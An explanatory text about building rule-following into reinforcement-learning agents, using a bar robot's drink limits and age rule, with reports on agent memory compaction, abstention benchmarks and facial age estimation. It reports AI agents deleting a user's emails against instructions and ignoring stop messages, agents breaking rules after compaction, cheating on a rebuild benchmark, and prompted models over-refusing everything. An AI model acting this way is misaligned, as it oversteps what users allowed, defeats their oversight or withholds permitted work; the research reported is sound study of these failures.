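Because the robot can always turn a customer away, the earlier threshold for the penalty, 1/(1 − γ), still applies. But the robot's own refusal moves the machine to "refused", and a refused customer buys nothing for the rest of the night. A robot with rewards for sales and no other rule would therefore do best by never refusing a card. The designer has to keep the penalty for serving minors as well, so that the robot has a reason to refuse bad cards.

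The designer must also choose what follows a violation. The machine in the table deducts P for every further drink. In Adalat and Belardinelli's scheme, violating a safety rule fixes the reward at zero or a negative constant for the rest of the run. That suits a car that has run a red light, since nothing it does later should make up for the violation. In a bar, the scheme would have the same drawback as a restraining bolt without a reset.

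### Counting drinks

The drinks limit needs a machine for each customer with four states, one each for zero, one, two and three drinks. Each serving moves the machine up one state, and a serving in the last state is a violation. Storing the current state takes two bits per customer.

One machine for the whole bar has to represent every combination of counts. With N customers there are 4^N combinations, which is 16 for two people, 1,048,576 for ten, and about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ for a hundred. A learning method that keeps a separate estimate for each state could never learn estimates for that many.

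The same information takes very little memory when stored person by person. Ten customers need 20 bits, and a hundred need 200 bits, or 25 bytes. The two descriptions agree, since 20 bits can take exactly 1,048,576 different values. The number of combinations matters only if the robot has to learn separately what to do in each one. It doesn't have to, because whether it may serve Ann depends only on Ann's count. It can look up each customer's count and apply the same four-case policy to everybody. The refused-ID rule adds one more bit per person.

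The separation is exact for compliance but not always for profit. If the bar has only five beers left, the most profitable way to sell them may depend on who is still allowed to drink.

### Why each record needs an owner

Keeping a separate count for each customer helps only if the robot can tell which count applies. It has to detect the event "served a drink to customer 17", and "customer 17" has to refer to the same person all night. Suppose the robot has served four drinks to a pair of twins it cannot tell apart. It has kept the rule if each twin had two drinks, but broken it if one twin had all four. Even a perfect detector for servings would output the same sequence of events in both cases.

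To be certain of keeping the rule, a robot must treat customers it cannot tell apart as one person, so the twins get three drinks between them. If it could not tell any of its customers apart, the whole bar would get three drinks a night, and the robot would have to stop serving everyone after a single refused card.

If the robot mistakenly merges two people into one record, it refuses drinks to someone who is entitled to them. If it splits one person into two records, for example because he has taken off his coat, his count restarts at zero and the new record shows no earlier refusal. Only the second mistake leads to violations. Real systems make both, at rates that depend on the recognition method.

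The robot can identify each customer by a number instead of a name, as long as the number stays the same from the first order to the last.

### Variables, counters and stacks

An ordinary reward machine cannot refer to "the same person", so the designer has to write a separate copy of the rule for every customer before the first one arrives. Several recent formalisms try to remove this limitation.

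First-order logic can describe objects and their properties, and can express statements about every object or some object. *FORM* (2025) puts first-order formulas on the transitions of a reward machine, so a single transition can cover an event involving any customer. Olivieri and colleagues put first-order formulas inside temporal logic. In their example, a warehouse robot has to be within a certain distance of an object whose ID is H123 and whose weight is below 10. A general-purpose solver evaluates the condition, so nobody has to program a separate detector for each part.

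This makes IDs and numbers easy to mention, but the drinks rules also need to refer to the same person at different moments. In Olivieri and colleagues' grammar, "every" and "some" apply within a single moment, so the grammar cannot express "for every person, if the robot refuses them at one moment, it serves them at no later moment". A designer can still write the rule for a specific person, such as H123.

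Donnelly and colleagues do allow this. Their machines can store a value when an event occurs and compare later events with it. One of their examples requires an agent that has moved north by any distance to move south by the same distance next. A machine for the bar could store the identity of a customer whose card was refused and compare the identity of each customer served later with it. Such a machine may have infinitely many states, because there is no limit to the values it might have to store.

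Four states are enough to track the limit of three drinks. The rule "never serve more drinks than customers have paid for" has no fixed maximum. The number of drinks paid for but not yet served can grow without limit, so a machine with a fixed number of states eventually cannot keep count. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a memory that the machine can extend without limit but read only from the top. For this rule, the machine would add a token to the stack for each drink paid for and remove one for each drink served. Serving a drink when the stack is empty would violate the rule.

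One stack can keep one such balance. If Ann and Ben have separate balances and their orders are interleaved, one stack is not enough, because Ann's tokens may lie beneath Ben's when she wants her drink. Even here, most of the difficulty comes from tracking each person separately. In a real bar, with a limited number of guests and a limited stock, finite machines would be enough for all these rules, and the richer formalisms mainly save the designer from writing hundreds of copies.

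### Language-model agents that lose the rule

All of these designs keep the rule and the record outside the learning part of the system, but many current agents don't. A language-model agent carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and executing the actions it requests. The agent's memory is mostly text that the model rereads at each call: the user's instructions, the model's replies and the results of its actions. The model can read only a limited amount at once, called its *context window*. When the text gets too long, the software usually has a model summarize it and continues from the summary, which developers call *compaction*. The summary may leave out a standing instruction such as "never serve anyone whose ID you refused", so the agent can lose the rule as well as the record of who it applies to.

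In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to suggest emails to delete or archive and to do nothing until she told it to. Yue, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, said this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that it triggered compaction, and "it lost my original instruction". The agent began to delete emails. Several messages telling it to stop had no effect, so she ran to the computer to end the program. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. Compaction would explain why the agent started deleting emails, but it doesn't obviously explain why the agent carried on after new messages had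 told it to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this case experimentally in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b a mailbox to review and told it not to act until instructed. Once the text had passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the software compacted it into a summary and sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of them afterwards. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary included it. Even when the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions.

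In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found a similar pattern in seven models from different developers. Each of the nine test tasks had a rule, such as not to email anyone outside the company, and a later request that would break it. With the rule in view, no model broke it. After compaction, the models broke it in 30 per cent of episodes, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In a sample of 81 compacted episodes, the models never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but did so in 40 per cent of cases when the summary left it out.

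Two further tests point to the summary as the cause. GLM-5.1 followed the rule when it read the whole text. It broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when given a summary with the rule removed, and never broke it when the rule was put back. Chen also had models work from each other's summaries. GLM-5.1's violation rate was 7 per cent with its own summaries and 53 per cent with DeepSeek's.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for house rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for rules like not deleting a live database, which models tend to follow without being told. "Do not serve minors" may well belong to the second group, but "no more than three drinks per person" is a house rule, and a model has no reason to guess it once compaction has removed it.

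Long tasks involve many compactions, and each summary builds on the one before. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules, which banned copying the original, wrapping it in new code and using the internet. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so losing the rules did not start the cheating in this study.

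Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary dropped 6.2 per cent of the constraints about what to build, 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that summaries are more likely to keep what the agent needs to continue. The agent's files also tend to contain traces of product requirements, which it can find again, but no traces of prohibitions it has obeyed.

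Even without compaction, agents can obey prohibitions less often as a conversation grows. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials with 12 models on a simulated software fault. Early on, the agent read a document listing three things to do in every reply and five things never to do. The document stayed in the context throughout. In a version where the software added about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73 per cent of trials at turn 5 and 33 per cent at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. The gap between requirements and prohibitions appeared in three of the four models with detailed data, and the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, hardly broke any rule. Gamage attributes the decline to diluted attention. Another factor may be that each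 reply with the incident number gives the model an example to copy, while a reply without bullet points doesn't remind it of the ban. All the rules concerned formatting, so the rates may not carry over to more serious prohibitions.

Compaction leaves enough room for the rule and the facts it depends on. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) treats compaction as a game in which a message of limited length must be enough to answer a later question. For the drinks limit with ten known customers, 20 bits are enough, which is less than three characters of ordinary text. In Chen's tests, restoring the rule word for word after each compaction took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. Compaction left the system message (the operator's instructions at the top of the text) untouched, and rules placed there were no less effective afterwards.

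Wang and colleagues keep the rules in a separate list. A small model reads each message from the user and adds any standing instruction to the list, which the software attaches to every summary. Ordinary summaries had kept 17 per cent of the instructions on average, while the list kept more than 90 per cent. When the researchers then asked a model to choose between an action that followed the instruction and one that broke it, it chose correctly 93 to 96 per cent of the time, up from about 54 per cent, which is little better than guessing. The small model reads only what the user writes, so it would preserve "no more than three drinks per person" but not the fact that customer 17 has already had two.

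## Acting when the customer's age is hidden

A robot with a perfect memory that never confuses two customers can still break the rule about minors. Without the guest register, it has to infer each customer's age from its sensor data.

### Two customers with the same history

Imagine two evenings that are identical until eleven o'clock, when a customer orders a beer. On one evening the customer is twenty-five, on the other seventeen, and the robot's camera and microphone deliver exactly the same data both times. No reward function can make the robot serve the adult and refuse the minor, for the following reasons:

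1. A policy chooses actions on the basis of the history, because the robot has nothing else to go on.
2. The history is the same on both evenings.
3. Any policy therefore serves the adult and the minor with the same probability.
4. A reward function affects the robot's behaviour only by determining which policy training selects.
5. So the robot treats the two customers alike, whatever the reward function.

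The first premise is true by definition, but software can violate it unnoticed. *EviCraft* (2026), a study of agents in the game Minecraft, points out that an agent's tools may read facts from the simulator that the agent itself never perceived. A simulated bar would have this flaw if the robot's "serve" routine looked up the customer's age. The robot would then follow the rule in tests but not in a real bar. When the study's agents really lacked a fact, giving them more time or using a stronger agent did not remove the limit.

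The fourth premise needs a qualification. If the robot also receives the reward as an input while it works, a penalty tells it that the customer it has just served is a minor. This information comes too late to stop it serving that beer, but would help it decide whether to serve the next one.

How often the second premise holds depends on the sensors and the customers, and exact matches are rare. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, prove a version that also covers near matches. Their agents look up a record, such as a flight reservation, before changing it, and a second record may fit the same description. Suppose one world has one matching record and another has two. If everything the agent may look up is the same in both worlds, it is equally likely in each to act before asking its first question. If the worlds only look similar, these probabilities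 can differ by at most the *total variation distance* between what the agent sees in each, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event in the two worlds.

Suppose the robot's only evidence is a visual check that flags 90 per cent of minors and 20 per cent of adults as possibly under age. The distance is then 0.7, so no policy based on this check can serve adults at a rate more than 70 percentage points above the rate for minors.

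A penalty of 10 for serving a minor correctly describes what the law forbids, even when the robot cannot see the customer's age. We can test this by giving the same reward to a robot that can check ages in the guest register. If that robot learns to keep the rule, the reward was right and the first robot lacked information. A reward that penalised serving anybody who looks young would fail the test, because even the robot with the register would learn to refuse adults who look young.

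A larger penalty makes the robot more reluctant to serve both customers, because it cannot tell them apart. Instructions also cannot help an agent tell apart cases that look the same to it. Zhao and colleagues added a line to the prompt telling agents to do only what the user's words authorised. For most agents, this cut the rate of acting on a single record by more than 20 points. But when the search returned only the first match, each agent's rates of acting with one record and with two were within 9 points of each other.

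### A thousand customers

The argument no longer applies if the robot does something that makes the histories differ, such as asking for an ID card. Suppose 1,000 customers each order one drink and 100 of them are minors. The visual check flags 90 of the minors and 180 of the 900 adults, which leaves 10 minors and 720 adults unflagged. Assume every customer carries an ID card and the cards are reliable, although in practice both cards and cameras can be wrong.

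| Policy | Minors served | Adults refused | Cards checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve everyone | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Serve only unflagged customers | 10 | 180 | 0 |
| Ask flagged customers for a card, serve the rest | 10 | 0 | 270 |
| Ask everyone for a card | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 900 | 0 |

Asking flagged customers for a card prevents no more violations than refusing them. It only recovers the 180 sales to adults. The 10 minors who get a drink are among the 730 customers the camera didn't flag, and the robot never asks those customers for a card. If it refused all flagged customers and asked the other 730 for a card, it would serve no minors but would turn away 180 adults.

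Without cards, the robot cannot serve any adults and be certain of keeping the rule, because both the flagged and unflagged groups include minors.

### When a check is worth its cost

A *belief* is the probability the agent assigns to each possible state, given its history. Before the robot looks at a customer, its belief that the customer is a minor is 10 per cent. If the visual check raises a flag, Bayes' rule gives

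P(minor | flag) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3.

The check flags most minors, but most of the people it flags are adults, because adults are nine times as common. The agent's belief that an unflagged customer is a minor is 0.01 / 0.73, or 1 in 73.

The drinks robot can follow the rule without a full belief about the bar, which would also cover what is in each glass and who is about to leave. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) describes agents that estimate only how likely each available action is to lead to a violation soon. For the robot, this is the probability that the person in front of it is under age.

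Let p be that probability. Serving an adult earns 1, serving a minor costs P, refusing earns 0 and checking a card costs c. The robot then has three options:

- Serving at once earns (1 − p) − pP on average.
- Refusing earns 0.
- Checking the card and serving only adults earns (1 − p) − c.

Checking is better than serving at once if c is below pP, the expected penalty that checking avoids, and better than refusing if c is below 1 − p, the expected sale that checking recovers. The robot should therefore check exactly when c is below both.

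With the usual penalty of 10, serving a flagged customer without checking a card would lose 2.67 on average, so the robot would refuse. Checking is worthwhile if the reward deduction for it is less than 0.67. The robot would serve an unflagged customer without a card, and checking is then worthwhile only if the deduction is less than 10/73, about 0.14.

One reward function can thus produce three of the policies in the table. If the penalty for a check is 0.05, the robot asks everyone. At 0.3 it asks only flagged customers, and at 1 it asks nobody and refuses those the camera flags. At 0.3 the robot correctly calculates that it will serve an average of 10 minors per thousand customers, and that its reward function penalizes this less than 730 more checks.

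If asking lowers the robot's reward by that amount, a penalty above 22 would make it ask everyone. So a reward can make the robot do the check that tells the two customers apart, even though no reward can make it distinguish them by sight. The penalty P has to be larger than for a robot that can see ages, because a 1-in-73 chance of a violation lowers the expected reward by only P/73. This calculation doesn't settle how heavily a possible violation ought to weigh.

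The *value of information* is the amount by which a check raises the expected reward, before subtracting the check's cost. According to *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), checking is worthwhile exactly when the result can change what the agent does next. An agent that applied this test to its stored information had 33.9 per cent lower verification costs than one with a fixed checking policy, and acted just as often when it was safe.

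If asking for a card lowers the reward by 0.05, the robot asks everyone whether or not the camera flags them, so the visual check adds nothing to the reward, even if using it carries no penalty. If asking lowers the reward by 0.3, the robot without a camera still asks everyone, and its total reward is 900 − 300 = 600 per thousand customers. With the camera, it asks only the 270 customers it flags, which increases the reward by 119, to 719, but also increases the number of minors served from 0 to 10. Better information improves compliance only if the reward function makes compliance worth the penalty for getting the remaining facts.

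Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which does not weigh the chance of an error against the burden of asking. An agent may act only if it has seen that every assumption behind the act is true, if the user has settled the doubtful ones, or if the agent discloses the doubt while the act can still be undone. Only the first condition helps much in the bar, because customers can settle which beer they want but not how old they are, and a drink can't be undone. Under this standard the robot would ask all 1,000 customers for ID, however burdensome the checks were.

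### The price of not seeing the state

In the bar example, not knowing the customer's age leads to lost sales, extra checks or violations. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, measured a similar effect in a simulated world. An agent has to cross a 7-by-7 grid, where some cells are unsafe, to reach a goal. It cannot see its position. At each step it receives one of five signals (safe, edge, near hazard, unsafe or goal), and many cells produce the same signal. The signal is random in 10 per cent of steps, and the agent's move is random in 30 per cent.

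The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step at the goal and incurs a cost of 1 for every step on an unsafe cell. Both totals use a discount factor of 0.9. The researchers limited the expected total cost to at most 0.692 instead of subtracting the cost from the reward. They compared three reference policies.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Position hidden, cost limit applies | 3.426 | 0.684 |
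| Position hidden, no cost limit | 3.898 | 1.302 |
| Position visible, cost limit applies | 4.162 | 0.692 |

The two policies with a cost limit have practically the same cost, but the one that can see the agent's position earns 21 per cent more reward. The grid and the rules for rewards and costs are the same for both, so the gap comes from not seeing the position. Dropping the limit lets the agent that cannot see its position ignore the unsafe cells, but this recovers less than two thirds of the lost reward and nearly doubles the cost.

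The figures for the hidden position come from an approximate solver, but their statistical error is tiny compared with the gap. The policy that cannot see the position is also more cautious. From some unsafe cells it heads for the edge of the grid, while the policy that can see the position takes the central corridor. This resembles the robot asking every customer for a card because it cannot tell who needs to show one. The limit allows a certain amount of time on unsafe cells, so it is looser than "never".

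Planning software calculated these three policies using a model of how the grid worked. Zaccaria and colleagues also trained agents with short memories. After 10,000 rounds of training, agents that used only the latest signal had an average reward of 1.599 and exceeded the cost limit by 0.682. Agents that also remembered the previous four signals and moves had an average reward of 3.329 and exceeded the limit by 0.237. Memory helps here because a sequence of signals narrows down the agent's position more than one signal can.

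Their proof that a short memory comes close to a full one assumes that old observations gradually lose their influence on the belief. This is reasonable when the hidden fact is the position of a moving agent, but not when it is a customer's age, which stays the same all night. A card that the robot saw at nine is just as informative at eleven, but a robot that remembers only its last four steps would have to ask for it again.

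### Whether current systems hold back

A robot that chooses between serving, refusing and asking must first recognise that it lacks a fact. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues tested this ability in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) using vision-language models, which take images and text as input and can plan a robot's actions. They used 1,250 photographs from five robotics datasets to generate 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Some instructions refer to an object that is not there or to one of several identical objects. Others are impossible or contradictory, or require a sense the robot lacks.

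Each model received a photograph, an instruction and a description of itself as a robot with a camera and a gripper, and had to say what it would do. Another model, GPT-5.4 Mini, then classified each answer as acting or abstaining (which included asking for clarification). Its labels matched human annotators' labels on 97.5 per cent of 200 sampled answers.

| Model | Abstained, all instructions | Abstained, missing sense or ability |
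|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 44.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 7.2% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview | 16.5% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 8.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 9.5% |

The right-hand column is closest to the problem in the bar. A typical instruction is to check whether an orange smells bad, which a camera cannot detect. GPT-5.4 often invented a physical test, such as squeezing or lifting the object, although it had no sensor to measure the result. Age may well be harder to recognise as a missing fact, because a photograph contains some evidence of age but none of smell.

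The models did worst when several objects fitted the description. They usually picked one and carried on, abstaining in only 2.6 per cent of cases. More reasoning did not help overall. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2 per cent of all instructions without extra reasoning and on 9.8 per cent at the highest setting.

The low rates partly reflect the prompt, which told the models to respond as a robot attempting to complete the task. When Yeke and colleagues added an explicit policy on abstaining and some examples, the rate on a subset of 1,000 instructions rose from 18.2 to 93.6 per cent for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4 to 88.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini. But every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100 per cent. The results therefore don't show whether the models became better at recognising missing facts or just refused more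 often.

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,636 questions that a robot should decline to answer with 1,636 answerable ones, all about scenes in indoor videos. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 42.8 per cent of the questions it should have declined, compared with 91.2 per cent for humans. But when the video lacked the information needed to answer, the model abstained 86.3 per cent of the time.

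Here, better prompting mostly produced more refusals. It raised one small model's abstention rate on the unanswerable questions from 28.6 to 75.9 per cent, but the model's overall accuracy in deciding when to abstain stayed at about 60 per cent because it now declined many answerable questions too. With a detailed prompt, a robot that explored its surroundings before answering abstained on practically every question, which in the bar would mean refusing every customer.

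Extra training seemed to work better, with a rate of 83 per cent and few mistaken refusals. But the results hardly changed when Wu and colleagues swapped the videos for random ones. The model had learned to recognise from the wording which questions are usually unanswerable. A drinks robot trained this way might ask for a card whenever it hears the word "beer", without looking at the customer.

Agents that work with software show the same weakness. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail, so that the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. Across 17 models, the average success rate was 80.6 per cent when the agent should act and 59.1 per cent when it should hold back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5 per cent of pairs. Some of these failures don't involve hidden facts. In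 some tasks, the agent could discover the problem only while working, and in 74 per cent of the failures on those tasks, it went ahead after seeing the problem in a tool's output.

In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) gave office assistants harmless-looking requests that would break a company rule, and hid the facts that made them violations. An assistant asked to share a folder with a new colleague, for example, could not tell from what it saw that one of the files was restricted to the personnel department. Under a prompt that told them not to ask unnecessary questions, five models each broke the rules in 54 to 59 of 60 cases. When the researchers put the rules in the prompt but still withheld the facts, the violation rate across all models fell from 95.3 to 40.7 per cent.

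This is consistent with the argument about identical histories. Knowing the rules can make a model cautious about every request that might fall under one, just as the robot can refuse or question everyone. The models may also have picked up hints in how users phrased their requests. To separate permitted from forbidden actions more reliably, Wu and Gong used a checking program with access to the hidden facts. It classified 93 per cent of the models' runs correctly, compared with 68.8 per cent for a filter limited to the visible content.

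Newer models are much better at following up a sign that something is missing. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to carry out irreversible actions, such as cancelling a reservation, when two records matched the description. When the search showed one record but reported a total of two, 36 earlier models acted in 54 per cent of runs. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always opened the second record and never acted. But when the search showed only the first record and gave no sign of another, they acted in 93 to 100 per cent of runs.

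A general warning that other records might match made the three newest models hold back in at least 85 per cent of runs, whether there were two matching records or only one. The warning was the same in both cases, so it could not help the models distinguish them.

Such cases can do real damage in customer service. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated store. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest did so in about a fifth. The researchers then made the search tool release an account only after the user gave a matching street address. When users were truthful and knew their street, the agents stopped changing the wrong account and completed 66.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 66.0 per cent when only one customer had that name and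 postcode.

This street check works like an ID check built into the tap, which keeps the robot from pouring until the customer shows a valid card. The robot then does not have to notice that it lacks a fact. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) similarly recommends that policy, not the model's reading of a request, determine which actions are serious enough to require a pause. However, the street check lets through anyone who knows the address, just as a tap that reads cards would serve a minor using an older sister's card.

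## How accurately machines recognise age and identity

The visual check in the last example flagged 90 per cent of minors and 20 per cent of adults, figures chosen for easy arithmetic. Real software that estimates age from a face can catch a larger share of minors, but only by sending many young adults to a card check. The legal age below is 18 unless stated otherwise.

### Estimating age from a face

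The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a large public test of software that estimates people's ages from photographs. Developers submit programs, and NIST runs them on photographs of people whose ages it knows and updates the results every few months.

In NIST's May 2026 update on age estimation, Dermalog's software had the lowest rate of mistaking under-age people for 25 or over, at 1.7 per cent, plus or minus one percentage point. Biometric Update's trade-press report, *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, gives this figure and says that average errors and the gaps between demographic groups are both shrinking.

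*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024; August 2025 edition) reports the results of running 33 programs on about eleven million photographs from four sources: visa applications in Mexico, police mugshots, immigration offices and border crossings. The immigration office photos have controlled lighting and a plain background. The border photos come from a webcam that an officer points at the traveller. The traveller's head is often turned, and a bright background often leaves the face dark.

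For people aged 18 to 24 in the office photos, the average error ranged from 2.2 years for the best program, made by Regula, to 5.9 years for the worst. On a set of 6.2 million visa photos that NIST has used since 2014, the best average error over all ages has fallen from 4.3 years to 2.6. In the 2014 test, NIST estimated that a 17-year-old had a 29 per cent chance of passing for 21.

### Why the average error misleads near the legal age

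An average error of 2.2 years is more than twice the gap between a customer who has just turned 17 and the limit of 18. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the true age, this average corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.8 years, and the software would judge the customer to be 18 or over 36 per cent of the time. With an average error of 1.3 years, the best in any trial discussed here, it would do so 27 per cent of the time.

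Shops and bars therefore use a *challenge age* above the legal one, commonly 25 where the limit is 18. Anyone who looks younger than 25 has to show a card. On the same bell curve, the 17-year-old would pass for 25 only 0.2 per cent of the time, but an adult who has just turned 27 would have to show a card 23 per cent of the time.

The test supports the second of these predictions well, but not the first. The table shows the share of people Regula's program judged to be 25 or over. Each figure is an average over twelve groups, one for each combination of two sexes and six regions of birth.

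| True age | Office photos | Border webcam |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 6.7% |
| 18 | 4.0% | 9.4% |
| 20 | 12% | 19% |
| 22 | 27% | 34% |
| 27 | 80% | 76% |
| 30 | 95% | 91% |

A fifth of the 27-year-olds in the office photos would have to show ID, roughly as predicted. But 2.4 per cent of the 17-year-olds were estimated to be 25 or older. The bell curve gives about 0.3 per cent for someone aged seventeen and a half, roughly the average age of that group, so the real rate is about seven times the predicted one. Large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts, partly because the software is much less accurate for some groups than for others. These are the errors that matter for the rule about minors, but they hardly affect the average error.

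The average error also counts overestimates and underestimates equally. One program from Neurotechnology and one from ROC both had an average error of 3.2 years for young adults in the office photos, but the Neurotechnology program estimated 16.9 per cent of 17-year-olds to be 25 or over, compared with 6.8 per cent for the ROC program. Across all 33 programs, this rate ranged from 1.9 to 52.2 per cent, with a median of 7.8, so a bar owner who knows only that the robot estimates age knows little about how often it will make this mistake.

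A low rate of wrongly challenged adults does not by itself show that a program estimates age accurately, because a program that guesses too high will challenge few adults but also let minors through. Biometric Update reports that in the May 2026 update, a program from Entrust wrongly challenged only 6.0 per cent of women and 12.8 per cent of men, among the lowest rates so far. In the 2025 edition, Viante.AI's program challenged the fewest adults, at 3.6 per cent, but took 37 per cent of 17-year-olds for 25 or over.

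### What the buffer costs

The fewer violations the bar will accept, the further the challenge age has to be above the legal age. In the office photos, the best programs needed a challenge age of 22 to keep the share of 17-year-olds who pass below 10 per cent. They needed 23 to keep it below 5 per cent and 26 to keep it below 1 per cent. With a legal age of 21, as in most of the United States, the hardest cases are the 20-year-olds, and keeping the share of them who pass below 1 per cent took a challenge age of at least 30.

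Hanaoka and colleagues also calculated the burden on adults, weighting every age from 18 to 71 equally. With Regula's program, 12.6 per cent of adults would have to show a card at a challenge age of 25, and 25.5 per cent at 31. Better software would barely reduce these figures if the challenge age stayed the same. At 25, even a perfect program would challenge everybody aged 18 to 24, who make up seven of the 54 ages, or 13 per cent. Almost the whole burden therefore comes from the buffer between 18 and the challenge age, which the bar needs only because the software makes mistakes. To reduce the burden, developers have to make the software accurate enough for a lower challenge age.

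Few bars have customers spread evenly up to age 71. If the adults in a bar were spread evenly from 18 to 30, the robot would ask about half of them for a card, based on Regula's pass rates for the office photos. In a student bar, so few customers would pass that the robot might as well ask everyone.

### Whom the errors affect

The averages in the table cover large differences between groups. In the office photos, Regula's program took 9 per cent of 17-year-old women born in West Africa for 25 or over, but 3 per cent of the men. It made no such mistake with 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe. The groups are small, and the figure for West African women could be off by about three points either way, but most programs took more under-age women than men for 25 or over. Some, including Daon's, took more men.

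Hanaoka and colleagues used region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, which NIST's records do not contain. They included 34 countries and left out places such as Britain, France and the United States, where birthplace is a poor guide to ancestry. They chose not to sort people by skin tone because the usual scale, the Fitzpatrick skin type, describes how easily skin burns in the sun, which is hard to measure from a photograph because the colours depend on the lighting and the camera. They also point out that software can pick up many other features, such as cheekbones, lips and eyelids.

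The largest recent government-funded trial, the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), tested systems from 13 suppliers for the Australian government, with about 28,000 facial image tests under controlled conditions. The trial's final report found "no significant evidence" of a systematic disparity in error rates across skin tones. But the Guardian then analysed the data and found that the software was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. Both findings could be right, because people with similar skin tones can differ in ancestry and facial features. The trial's own summary reports weaker accuracy near the age limits for women and for "non-Caucasian users", and says that Indigenous people are underrepresented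 in the training data.

Missing data is a wider problem. The *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out to examine data gaps in all kinds of age checks but came to focus on faces, where the evidence of gaps was clearest.

The best systems in the Australian trial had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years, well below the 2.2 years in NIST's test. The gap may reflect the ages of the people tested rather than better systems. The trial included tests in schools, and young people's ages are easier to estimate because faces change quickly in childhood. In NIST's office photos, Regula's average error for boys aged 14 to 17 was also 1.5 years.

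The trial's report describes a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit, and Biometric Update concludes that a bar with a limit of 18 should probably set its threshold at 21. NIST's results suggest that this is too low, because even the best programs would then let at least one 17-year-old in ten pass. The trial report's warning that age estimation cannot enforce an exact limit without either errors or a buffer is better supported.

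### Predicting age from behaviour

Online services often have no photograph of the user and infer age from behaviour instead. On 20 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* that ChatGPT would try to identify accounts belonging to people under 18. Its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, lists some of the evidence: the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use the service, how they use the account and how long it has existed. If the system estimates that someone may be under 18, it applies extra protections to the account, even if the person gave an adult's date of birth when signing up. An adult can remove these protections by sending a live selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona.

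The help page says that the prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. In March 2026 The Decoder, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that the system had classified minors as adults in roughly 12 per cent of cases. With about 100 million under-age users a week, that would be some 12 million people. The rate is higher than the 2.4 or 6.7 per cent for Regula's program on 17-year-olds, but the rates are hard to compare because ChatGPT's under-age users include younger teenagers and OpenAI has not published the threshold it used.

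Nobody has published a comparable rate for adults whom the system takes for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version, and Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) claims that YouTube's earlier system caught "countless" adults. Such reports don't establish how common the mistake is. They also overrepresent it relative to the opposite mistake, because adults placed in the teenage version complain, while a fifteen-year-old given the adult version has little reason to report it.

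A drinks robot could hardly use this method anyway. ChatGPT can collect evidence for months, whereas the robot has perhaps a minute. In that time it might observe clues such as a customer's choice of drink or companions, but these are weak evidence and easy to fake.

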